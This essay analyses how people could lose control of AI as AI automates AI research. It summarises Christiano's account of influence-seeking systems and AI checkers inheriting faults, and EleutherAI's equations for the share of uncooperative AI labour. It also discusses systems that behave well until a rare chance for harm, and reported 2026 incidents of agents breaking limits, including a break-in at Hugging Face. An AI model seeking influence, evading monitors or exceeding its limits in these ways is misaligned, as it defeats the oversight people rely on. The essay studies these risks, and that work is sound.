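Unlike aircraft, AI systems are starting to help design their own successors and review their safety. Companies use them to write code and run experiments for the next model, and to check other models for bad behaviour. If some of these systems misbehave and nobody notices, the next models could be worse behaved and harder to check. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats this automation of AI companies' research as a leading hypothesis about how people could lose control of AI.

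Antibiotic resistance is the closest of the older cases, but bacteria don't help to run the laboratory that tests for resistance.

### Losing control slowly

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an early, two-part account of how this might happen. In the first part, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as higher profit or fewer reported crimes, but not the things those measures stand for. A police force could reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to do this unaided, so they hand that job to AI, which also pursues something measurable.

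The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, so training may not distinguish it from a system that does what its developers want. Christiano thought it very plausible that developers would produce such influence-seeking systems by default. He also gave a reason for hope. Developers change models in small steps, and might get one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to be useful.

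Christiano compares attempts to suppress these systems to an immune system. These attempts work only while the checker understands more than the system it checks. Once AI systems understand more than people do, the checkers must also be AI systems, and training could give them the same fault. *What failure looks like* also suggests that small failures may not prompt the repairs needed to prevent a large one. If companies deal well with every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one to justify an expensive response before the failure that nobody can recover from.

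In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people might be unable to reverse course once they have delegated most of the world's work to AI systems. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop them from taking it back.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how the same outcome could come about without AI systems seeking power. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies need workers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and people lose the power to make institutions do so. This would weaken several of the checks that held back earlier declines, such as strikes, which achieve little when the strikers' labour isn't needed.

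Failure may also have no single cause. The personal post *Catastrophe through Chaos*, by a member of Apollo Research, describes a world in which AI guardrails are always just good enough to make the next release seem reasonable. In that world, small accidents are common but none justifies stopping, and everyone is under so much pressure that they can't coordinate. The post's author used to expect something closer to Christiano's story.

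### A model of AI building AI

These accounts describe opposing effects, since more capable AI could be better both at misbehaving and at catching misbehaviour, but they leave open which effect is stronger. In 2026 the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to quantify these effects in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a post written mainly by David Johnston.

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools: cooperative work, which helps keep future systems open to oversight and correction, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, because a new AI system inherits much of its training data, tools and methods from the last one. Work is sorted by task rather than by system, so a system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks puts 5% of its work into the uncooperative pool.

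Most of the model's quantities have to be estimated from thin evidence:

| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start | Tests find about 2.5%, and EleutherAI guesses that they catch half |
| h | Human labour as a multiple of AI labour | 5 at the start, then shrinking | A guess that AI makes developers about 20% faster |
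| k | Leakage, the share of cooperative and human work that accidentally turns out uncooperative | 0.062 | The value that would keep the present share steady |
| r | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, relative to cooperative work | 1 | An assumption of equality |
| ρ | Speed of repair once people know about a problem | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves in about four months in Anthropic's reports |
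| d | Share of intercepted work that is thrown away rather than put right | 0.7 | A rule of thumb |
| v | How well uncooperative work creates blind spots, relative to how well cooperative work removes them | 2 | Judgement |
| γ | Speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |

If O is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have learned to find and fix, the uncooperative share changes as follows:

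G = k(1 − q + h) + rq

T = 1 − q + h + rq − dOG

change in q = γ × [(1 − O)G ÷ T − q]

G is the uncooperative work produced before any repair. Some of it leaks from cooperative AI and from people, and the rest comes from uncooperative work reproducing itself. Repair removes a fraction O of G. The remainder, divided by total output T, is the uncooperative share of new work. As new systems replace old ones, q moves towards that share.

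In the model, one unit of time is how long AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Faster AI progress therefore makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change where the share ends up.

The repaired fraction depends on three stocks, which are the known problems that people have fixed (s), the known problems they have not fixed yet (b), and their blind spots (e):

O = s ÷ (s + b + e)

change in b = m(1 − q + h) ÷ T − ρb − b

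change in s = ρb − s

change in e = c + vmq ÷ T − e

People and cooperative AI find problems at a rate set by m, and repairing those problems moves them from b to s. Blind spots grow because larger and more automated systems are harder to check even if none of them misbehaves (the term c), and because uncooperative work adds more. The last term in each equation subtracts the stock itself because past work covers a smaller part of a growing system. In the central case, m and c are both close to 1.

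### With a constant rate of repair

The model is easier to follow with most of these complications removed. Suppose that both kinds of work reproduce equally well, human labour has become negligible, people put intercepted work right instead of discarding it, and the repaired fraction never changes. If each generation of systems completely replaces the last, then

next q = (1 − O) × [k(1 − q) + q]

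Take 100 units of work, of which 10 are uncooperative, with k = 0.05 and O = 0.5. The 10 units reproduce themselves, and the other 90 leak 4.5 more, which makes 14.5. Repair removes half, so the next generation has an uncooperative share of 7.25%. The share keeps falling until repair removes exactly as much as leakage adds:

resting share = (1 − O)k ÷ (k + O − Ok)

The share settles at 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or 4.8%, wherever it starts. From 50%, it falls to 26%, then 15%, then 10%, and eventually reaches the same 4.8% as it would from zero.

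The equation for the next share has the same form as the shortfall formula. The carry-over factor a is (1 − O)(1 − k), and the outside pressure u is (1 − O)k:

| Repaired fraction, O | Carry-over factor, a | Added each generation, u | Resting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 100% |

Here the carry-over factor is below 1 in every row, so the decline never reinforces itself, even though uncooperative work produces more of the same. Weak repair still leads to a bad result. Cutting the repaired fraction from 0.5 to 0.2 more than triples the resting share, and with no repair, small leaks eventually fill the whole pool because nothing removes them.

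### When misbehaviour weakens repair

Now suppose that the repaired fraction, O, falls as the uncooperative share, q, rises, because there is less cooperative work to find problems and more uncooperative work creating blind spots. If O falls by one percentage point for each point of q, then O = 0.5 − q until it reaches zero. With k still at 0.05, the resting share rises only from 4.8% to 6.0%, but there is now a tipping point at 44%. A share pushed up to 30% drops to 27% in the next generation and keeps falling towards 6%, whereas at 50% no repair is left and the share rises to 100%.

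The carry-over factor now depends on the current uncooperative share. When that share is near 6%, one extra percentage point leads to 0.64 of a point in the next generation, so disturbances fade. Near 44%, one extra point leads to 1.36 points, so they grow. People who think misbehaviour corrects itself and people who think it builds on itself could therefore both be right about the same system at different stages.

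If each percentage point of uncooperative share instead reduces repair by two points, the share rises to 100% from any starting point, but slowly at first. Starting from 5%, it grows by 0.85 points in the first generation, 0.66 in the second and only about 0.12 in the twenty-fourth, so it would appear to be levelling off at around 11%. The increases then get larger again, and the share passes 25% after about 54 generations.

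In EleutherAI's full equations, people fix a smaller fraction of misbehaviour as the uncooperative share of work grows, which lets that share grow further. In the central case, they fix about 28% of misbehaviour when there is hardly any uncooperative work, about 19% when the uncooperative share is a quarter, and about 11% when it is a half. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%, whereas it would settle at about 16% if people kept fixing 28% of misbehaviour.

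### The central path and what would rescue it

A resting share of 25% would mean that a quarter of the AI labour building new AI was making it harder to correct. EleutherAI calls anything above 10% high risk, though it says the exact line is arbitrary. On the central path, the share crosses 10% when AI labour reaches ten times the present amount of human labour. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, that would happen about 1.4 years after it equals the present amount of human labour. The share then rises more slowly, passing 20% more than five years after that point of equality.

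No single handover decides the outcome. AI labour overtakes human labour about a year from the start, but the equations don't change at that point.

EleutherAI found four changes that would each be enough to bring the resting share below 10%. With luck, leakage could turn out to be about half the estimate, or uncooperative work could reproduce at least 30% less effectively than cooperative work. Companies could also make about three times as much effort to detect misbehaviour, relative to their spending on AI development, or fix known problems about six times as fast.

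In the model, investing in detection is better than investing in repair because people can only repair what they have found. Even extremely fast repair leaves a share of about 8%. On this basis, EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety, though it calls the calculation crude.

Much higher leakage would be much harder to contain. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a new model turns against its developers quite suddenly. EleutherAI represents this by raising leakage to 0.9, which means nine-tenths of the effort to produce cooperative systems instead produces uncooperative ones. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then take about a thirtyfold increase in both detection and the speed of repair.

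### One resting point or two

Whether the full model has a point of no return depends on very small differences. In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, a companion post, Johnston notes that if uncooperative work reproduced only 3–4% more effectively, it would take over completely. Solving the equations with human labour negligible and every other parameter at its central value shows why:

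| How well uncooperative work reproduces | Lower resting share | Tipping point | Where the share can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% worse than cooperative work | 24% | None | 24% |
| Equally well | 25% | 93% | 25% or 100% |
| 2% better | 30% | 73% | 30% or 100% |
| 3% better | 35% | 61% | 35% or 100% |
| 4% better | None | None | 100% |

As uncooperative work gets better at reproducing, the lower resting share rises and the tipping point falls, until they meet and both disappear. After that, repair is too weak to stop the share of uncooperative work from rising, whatever its level.

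The tipping point also depends on what people do with the misbehaving work they intercept. If they correct the work, it joins the cooperative pool, but if they discard it, the pool gains nothing. When the two kinds of work reproduce equally well, the tipping point exists only if people discard more than about two-thirds of what they intercept. The central estimate of that share is 0.7, just above the threshold, and EleutherAI has no direct measurement to support it. The lower resting share depends much less on how much people discard, and would be about 19% even if they discarded nothing.

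### Correcting early and correcting late

In this model, a one-off reduction in the share of uncooperative systems achieves little, however early it comes. EleutherAI found that on the central path the share later climbed to the same level, even when it started lower or human developers were less prone to accidental leaks. Early action helps only if it changes something lasting, such as how much effort goes into detection.

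Lasting improvements can also work late. If companies tripled their detection effort on the central path, the equations would have a single resting point just under 10%, and the share would fall towards it even from 80%. Timing matters more when there are two resting points. Suppose uncooperative work reproduces 4% better than cooperative work for some years, and then people cut that advantage to 2%. The share falls back to 30% if it is still below 73% when they do this, but the improvement fails if the share is already above that level.

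These results make late correction look easier than it would be. EleutherAI designed the model for a world where cooperative work is a large majority. When it isn't, the cooperative systems might run out of capacity, and the uncooperative ones might actively fight them, a possibility the equations leave out. The results also depend on people still being able to triple detection when 80% of AI labour is uncooperative. Christiano argues that by then they might not be able to. The case for acting early therefore depends mostly on what people could still do later, which the model can't determine.

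If leakage and reproduction vary over time, bad spells also matter more than good ones, because a good spell adds little lasting safety, while a bad one can push the share past a point from which it doesn't return. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible values, and the share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. When the rates also varied over time, this happened in 20% to 29% of runs, depending on how large and how extreme the swings were.

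### Paths that look alike

The observed rate of misbehaviour depends on both the true rate and the fraction that testers detect. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that testers are catching half of a true rate of 5% or a tenth of a true rate of 25%. The observed rate would also stay flat if the true rate doubled while the detected fraction halved. At the end of the central path, testers would detect about a third of the misbehaviour, so they would observe a rate of roughly 8.5% when the true rate was 25%.

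Observed misbehaviour is still somewhat informative. EleutherAI split its runs by whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level when AI labour equalled human labour. Of the runs at or below today's level, 60% ended below the 10% line, compared with 29% of the runs above today's level. Splitting them when AI labour was five times human labour gave 79% and 22%. This is because uncooperative work takes time to weaken detection much, so a sudden rise in misbehaviour usually shows up first.

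But every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a low observed rate can never prove that things are going well. A high rate can prove that they are going badly because, leaving false alarms aside, people can't detect more misbehaviour than there is.

The hardest system to notice would be one that behaves well almost all the time and waits for a rare chance to do serious harm. Johnston argues that as long as such systems are a small minority, they probably couldn't suppress the research that would expose them. If they could spoil one study in fifty, the other forty-nine would probably still lead researchers to the answer. He doesn't claim that this argument is conclusive.

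### Does misbehaviour pass from one generation to the next?

The most questionable assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. When an AI cheats on a coding test, it doesn't usually make its successor more likely to cheat. Johnston describes the current amount of deliberate reproduction as "almost none". *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's simpler introduction to the model, attributes nearly all uncooperative behaviour today to leakage. EleutherAI treats all such behaviour as self-reproducing because it expects reproduction to become more common, but admits this is a crude way to represent that expectation.

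If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. With no reproduction, leakage at the central rate could not raise it much above 5%. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 which of these is closer to the truth, because they showed that AI agents sometimes break out of their limits, but not that a later model inherited the tendency.

Several other parameters are little more than guesses. EleutherAI sees no strong reason to set v, the advantage of uncooperative work in creating blind spots, at 2 rather than 10. The estimate of leakage depends on today's misbehaviour rate being steady. Leakage might rise as AI systems pursue more ambitious goals that conflict with their rules, or fall if AI developers prove more reliable than human ones. The 35% of runs that ended well therefore reflects the ranges EleutherAI chose and isn't an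 estimate of the probability of a good future. Johnston himself doesn't put much weight on the model's predictions.

The model also holds policy fixed, so nobody in it responds to bad news by spending more on detection or stopping a training run, although OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026. It therefore shows what would happen if people kept making the same effort, not that they would fail to correct AI. On the other hand, it assumes that people never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work, so it leaves out one drawback of trying harder to catch uncooperative work.

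One early check supported the model. If detection improves, newer tests should find more misbehaviour in the same old AI systems, and Anthropic's reports mostly show this. But almost any theory in which tests improve would predict the same result, and a reader of Johnston's companion post pointed out that newer tests might just raise more false alarms.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that models have been getting better behaved as they become more capable. Its author had seen little serious scheming or collusion between models, so developers could use some models to monitor others, even once people could no longer do so reliably on their own. If that continued, the monitors would keep pace with the models they monitor. The post gives its author's intuitions, and it predates the break-in at Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. It also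 concedes that behaviour is not improving fast enough for the rising stakes, and that if models did start to scheme, people would struggle even to measure the problem.

EleutherAI recommends that companies keep their old AI systems, along with the tests and working conditions of the time, so that researchers can re-examine them with better tools. If successive tests stop finding new misbehaviour in a system, they have probably found nearly all of it, and researchers can then work out how much the original tests missed. Researchers could also look for signs that the misbehaviour influenced later systems. The results would come late, but they would replace guesses about leakage and reproduction, the two quantities that matter most in the model.

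## How can a self-reinforcing decline be told from a passing one?

Researchers could re-examine old AI systems, as EleutherAI recommends, to learn whether misbehaviour passes from one model to the next. Nobody can re-run a company's promises or a government's rules like this, so anyone checking those for a self-reinforcing decline has only a few years of history to work from. At first, a decline that will level off looks much like one that will keep growing.

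### The same curve from different causes

Even a perfect record of the shortfall cannot show by itself whether a decline is self-reinforcing. For example, the shortfall could grow from 2 to 4.4, 7.3 and then 10.7 because the carry-over factor is 1.2 and outside pressure stays at 2. A carry-over factor of 1 produces the same figures if outside pressure grows by 20% each period, from 2 to 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5. If the pressure then ended, the shortfall would keep growing with a factor of 1.2, whereas it would stop growing with a factor of 1. Statisticians call it an identification problem when data fit more than one explanation equally well. The problem applies to AI because rapid progress has probably made outside pressure grow.

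Park, Kim and Han (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *The enrichment paradox*, which models how people lose skills that they hand over to machines. They fitted four models of decline to seven average scores from an international mathematics test, covering 2003 to 2022, and the models explained between 82% and 92% of the variation. In their preferred model, the speed of learning could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect on the fit. They could narrow that range only by adding data from 15 countries that had adopted the internet at different rates. Internet use is a crude stand-in for handing over mental work, so the preferred model may still be wrong. The other three models predict that skills would recover if people stopped using the machines, but the preferred one predicts that badly eroded skills would hardly recover.

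If something unrelated to safety, such as a chip shortage, slowed the growth of AI capabilities for a year, researchers could check whether safety efforts kept weakening just as fast. If they did, rising capability would be a poor explanation for the decline. Researchers can also compare companies or countries under different amounts of pressure.

### Too few points, and a bad place to start

Real measurements also contain errors. Suppose outside pressure is constant at 2, and each measurement of the shortfall has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An observer checks whether the latest rise is larger than the first one measured, which would suggest that the decline is speeding up. The chance of seeing this is:

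| Carry-over factor | After 4 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 39% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 70% | Over 99% |

After four periods, an apparent acceleration is less than twice as likely with a factor of 1.2 as with 0.8, so it is only weak evidence that the decline is reinforcing itself. The evidence is much stronger after ten periods, but if the factor is 1.2, the shortfall has grown from about 11 to 52 in the meantime. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn that regulators who wait for conclusive evidence about AI may get it only when acting costs more or achieves less.

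Another source of error is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a company has four serious incidents in an average half-year, and the number varies by chance. After a half-year with eight, the company announces reforms. There is a 95% chance that the next half-year will have fewer than eight, even if the reforms do nothing. Someone who looked only at incidents would probably conclude that the company had corrected itself.

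Regression to the mean can also exaggerate a decline. Between September and November 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. That autumn was unusually good for AI safety, so anyone who measures from it is likely to find a decline, even if the long-run average has not changed.

### Warning signs from ecology and climate science

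Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with lakes, fisheries and ice ages. A lake can absorb fertiliser for years and then turn from clear to murky within a season. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) helped establish the idea that some systems show statistical signs before they reach such a tipping point, mainly a slower recovery from small disturbances.

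The shortfall formula shows why. If a is below 1 and outside pressure varies randomly around a fixed average, the shortfall fluctuates around a resting level. A disturbance pushes it away from that level, and a is the share of the disturbance left after one period. As a approaches 1, three things change together:

| Carry-over factor, also the correlation between successive values | Periods for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, if the random shocks have a variance of 1 |
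|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As the carry-over factor approaches 1, recovery slows, each value resembles the previous one more closely, and the variance rises because new shocks arrive before earlier ones have faded. In principle, people could use these signs to detect the change before the decline became self-reinforcing.

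Researchers can measure recovery directly by disturbing a system and timing its return. The other two signs require a long series of evenly spaced measurements. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012), Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues first remove any long-term trend, because a trend can create false signs. They then calculate the standard deviation and the correlation between successive values within a window covering half the series, move the window along by one measurement, and repeat. For each sign, they compare every pair of results and calculate Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in which the later result is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A tau of 1 means that the sign rose throughout, and 0 means no overall trend. In a simulation of overgrazing with 970 measurements before the collapse, the correlation between successive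 values had a tau of 0.94.

These warning signs have also appeared in real systems. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The signs appeared more than a year before the first lake's food web had finished changing. Other researchers have found them before epileptic seizures and in laboratory populations near collapse. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews many such successes, but also cases in climate and ecology where the signs did not appear. The few studies of human societies it covers had mixed results.

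### Why known collapses mislead

Many of the apparent successes come from records of systems already known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how this can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that would die out if their numbers fell below a threshold. Conditions never got worse, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. When they examined only those 266, they found that variance and correlation had often risen before the collapse.

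The signs came from a chance run of losses. To die out by chance, a population must fall far from its normal size through quick, repeated losses, and during that fall successive population sizes are similar while the overall spread is large. Most populations that start such a fall recover, but a study that looks only at known collapses leaves them out.

The name "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from court cases. A random innocent person may be very unlikely to match a witness's description, but in a large city several innocent people may still match it. Similarly, suppose 1,000 stable populations each have a 1% chance of dying out, while ten deteriorating populations are certain to die out. About 20 will die out, and about half of those will have been stable. Records of AI companies that suffered disasters would have the same bias unless researchers also studied similar companies that didn't.

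Even when a system really is approaching a tipping point, the signs can be hard to detect. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fitted models to three records and simulated each system 500 times as stable and 500 times as heading for collapse. They then checked how well rising variance told the two apart:

| Record | Measurements | Collapses caught if 5% of stable systems cause false alarms | False alarms if the test must catch 90% of collapses |
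|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

Rising variance was nearly useless as a warning sign for the water fleas and the ice core, since a test that raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses. A method that compared full models of a stable and a deteriorating system did better, catching 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses. But it assumed the right kind of model, and the simulations matched that assumption.

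Some collapses give no such signs. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those that slowly lose stability, those that collapse after a random shock, and those that fail because conditions change too fast for them to adjust. The usual signs apply only to the first kind. AI safety may be more vulnerable to the other two kinds of failure, since an election can suddenly remove a rule and AI can improve faster than institutions adapt. The signs can also appear before harmless changes. A review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), therefore advises treating them as evidence about resilience, not as predictions of collapse.

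### Is any AI safety record long enough?

No public record of AI safety is nearly long or consistent enough for these methods. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies only a few times, with changing indicators. Anthropic's policy has had eight versions, but the company publishes them at irregular intervals and they don't share a scale. Even monthly scores of safety commitments from September 2023 to December 2026 would give only 40 points. The simulated population had the same number of points, and rising variance detected a quarter of the collapses under favourable assumptions.

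Climate scientists are also short of data. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of an ocean current system, reports that researchers need about 75 years of data to detect a rise in correlation at a point where 50 years is enough to detect a rise in variance. The record's length matters relative to how quickly the system recovers. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* uses windows of only five minutes, but each contains 100 measurements of a sleeper's brain activity.

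AI companies may have internal records that are more like the sleep data. They could run a fixed set of tests on their agents every day and record how often the agents broke a rule. But each new model would interrupt the series, and better detection would raise the recorded rate even if behaviour had not changed. EleutherAI's good and bad paths could also have nearly the same observed rate of misbehaviour. Daily tests might reveal a problem with the models, but they would show little about whether companies and governments were becoming less willing to respond.

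### Four tests that need less data

Another approach is to look for mechanisms by which one shortfall would cause the next. This requires fewer measurements but needs a comparison, like the untouched lake in the predator experiment.

| Event | Evidence for self-reinforcement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A company weakens a safety rule | Rivals that had no such plan weaken theirs and cite the first company | Rivals keep their rules, or had already decided to weaken them |
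| A company adds safeguards after an incident | The safeguards erode faster as they get weaker, or each recovery takes longer than the last | The safeguards stay in place after public attention fades |
| Safety staff leave | Their posts stay empty or lose authority, and more departures follow | People with similar skill and authority replace them and still object to bad decisions |
| A government drops a rule | The cost of restoring it rises faster than the cost of complying in places that kept it | The cost stays level, falls, or rises equally in both places |

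Citations of rivals are useful evidence because they leave a public record, which the disclosure rules in OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53 help create. But a company may cite a rival to excuse something it wanted to do anyway, so investigators would need to know when it began planning the change, as Karnofsky's account shows for Anthropic. The number of retreats that each one prompts also matters. If each retreat prompts an average of 0.5 more of the same size, one retreat leads to a total of two, including the first. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. Above an average of one, retreats could keep spreading until few companies had any rules left to weaken.

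Tracking safeguards is better than counting incidents, because the number of incidents would probably fall after a bad period anyway. For example, outside evaluators could record each quarter how much of OpenAI's tool-using training its monitors cover. A fall from 100% to 95%, 90% and 85% would fit steady pressure to save computing power. A fall from 100% to 98%, 94% and 86% would be more worrying, because each loss is twice the one before. Growing outside pressure could also produce that second pattern, so evaluators would need to ask why managers made each cut.

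A few good recoveries would not prove that the system was safe either. Scheffer and colleagues describe how Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms with help from neighbouring reefs, and scientists considered them highly resilient. In the 1980s a disease killed the sea urchins across the region, and the reefs collapsed together. AI companies might similarly recover from separate incidents by hiring experts from one another or copying one another's fixes, but fail if the same flaw affected all of them at once.

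Headcount is a poor measure of whether companies replace departing safety staff, because a company can hire ten junior researchers after losing the one person who could delay a release. Better measures are whether the new person has the same access and authority, how long the post was empty, and whether safety staff leave faster than other researchers at the company. Safety work can also decline at one company without declining across the field. OpenAI lost a critic when Leike moved to Anthropic, but he continued to work on safety there. The field is in self-reinforcing decline only if departures reduce the total amount of effective safety work, rather than just moving it elsewhere.

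Restoring a rule can become more expensive simply because the industry has grown. Suppose a testing rule would have cost companies $10 million a year when a government dropped it, and would cost them $20 million a year if restored two years later. If the annual cost of complying rose from $10 million to $16 million in a similar country that kept the rule, only $4 million of the increase can plausibly come from dropping it. Political obstacles matter too, such as the number of companies lobbying against the rule or the concessions legislators need to make to pass it. Freitas-Groff found no sign that ordinary state policies built their own support over time, so evidence of rising opposition to an AI rule would be more informative than another example of a rule that stayed dropped.

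None of these tests is decisive alone, and their results may not be independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the decline is self-reinforcing, and all four tests then point that way. If each result is twice as likely when the decline is self-reinforcing than when it is passing, and the results are independent, the chance rises to 80%. But one political shock could lead rivals to retreat, drive out staff and make a rule harder to restore in the same year. If the four results provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance rises to just 50%.

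## When is it best to act?

It may take years to find out whether the decline causes further decline. People with money or political goodwill have to decide before then whether to use it now or save it. The right choice depends on how the shortfall would change if they did nothing, and on how much more they could achieve with the same effort later.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a donor can pay for work that removes one unit of the shortfall today. If nobody removed it, that unit would become *a* units after one period, *a* × *a* after two, and *a*^T after T periods. Work done now therefore lowers the shortfall T periods later by *a*^T. If the donor waits until then, the same money removes some other amount, k. Waiting is better when

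k > *a*^T

Outside pressure does not affect which date is better for acting, because it adds the same amount to both results. Events after the later date do not affect this either, because they multiply both results by the same factor.

Over five periods, the threshold is 0.33 if *a* is 0.8, 1 if *a* is 1, and 2.5 if *a* is 1.2. When *a* is 0.8, the shortfall shrinks by itself, and waiting can be better even if later work is only half as effective, because two-thirds of what the donor removed today would have disappeared anyway. Later work has to be far more effective when *a* is 1.2, because the shortfall grows by itself. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation buys only 16% more work after five years, so with yearly periods and *a* at 1.2, the donor should spend now unless each hour of work will also achieve more than twice as much.

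This rule applies to removing some of the shortfall once. A law or a team of inspectors, however, lowers outside pressure in every period. If a measure lowers that pressure by one unit in each of ten periods, the final shortfall is smaller by 4.5 when *a* is 0.8, by 10 when *a* is 1, and by 26 when *a* is 1.2. A government that starts the measure five periods late still gets 75% of the benefit when *a* is 0.8, but only 50% when it is 1 and 29% when it is 1.2.

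### Harm in the meantime

The rule so far counts only the final shortfall. That makes sense if all the danger comes at one moment, such as the release of the first AI system able to overpower its developers. But a shortfall can also do harm in every period, for example through break-ins or a small yearly chance of catastrophe.

Suppose each unit of shortfall does one unit of harm per period, and *a* is 1. Over ten periods, removing a unit now avoids 10 units of harm. Removing it after five periods avoids only 5, so later work has to be twice as effective to make up for the delay. The same calculation gives these thresholds for a wait of five periods:

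| Carry-over factor | Only the final shortfall counts | Harm counts for 10 periods | Harm counts for 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Counting harm changes the answer most for people who expect repair. With *a* at 0.8, they could accept later work that was a third as effective as work done now if only the final outcome mattered, but if harm is already happening, later work has to be at least as effective.

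### What people learn by waiting

Later work might be better mainly because people will know more. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. So k rises as people learn about the technology and falls as it becomes entrenched.

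Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had shown in 1974 how to value that kind of flexibility when deciding whether to preserve natural areas. If a dam would permanently flood a valley, and people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, they should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. If they build now, they can't use what they learn later. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

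In AI policy, option value can support either passing a rule now or waiting. Suppose legislators think there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and they will know for certain in a year. If it is dangerous, having no rule does 10 units of harm in total, including 2 in the first year. If it is safe, having a rule does 5 units of harm, including 1 in the first year. A mistake they can undo does only the first year's harm, while one they can't undo does the full amount.

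| What can't be undone | Expected cost of a rule now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the harm nor the rule is permanent | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Only the harm | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Only the rule | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The legislators should act now if the harm is permanent but the rule can be reversed, even though they think the model is probably safe. They should wait if only the rule is permanent.

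With AI, a mistaken rule and a failure to regulate can both be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Laws that narrowly pass tend to last for decades, as Freitas-Groff found, and laws that narrowly fail tend to remain unpassed for as long. Legislators can limit the harm from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date, but extinction is permanent. Option value therefore favours early rules against the worst dangers, but it is a much weaker reason for early rules against harms that people can repair.

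### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should be slow to restrict AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they say that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect restrictions to gain little time, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted more time would have to control downloadable models too, and then perhaps research.

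They also worry that such powers outlast their original purpose. After terrorists began using dynamite, the United States expanded its surveillance and kept it. But their other main example shows that restrictions can be undone. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations rolled the limits back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

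Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, whatever their source. Governments could help hospitals and power companies find security flaws in their software, and could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear, so governments would gain little by waiting. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Reducing it would raise k for everyone.

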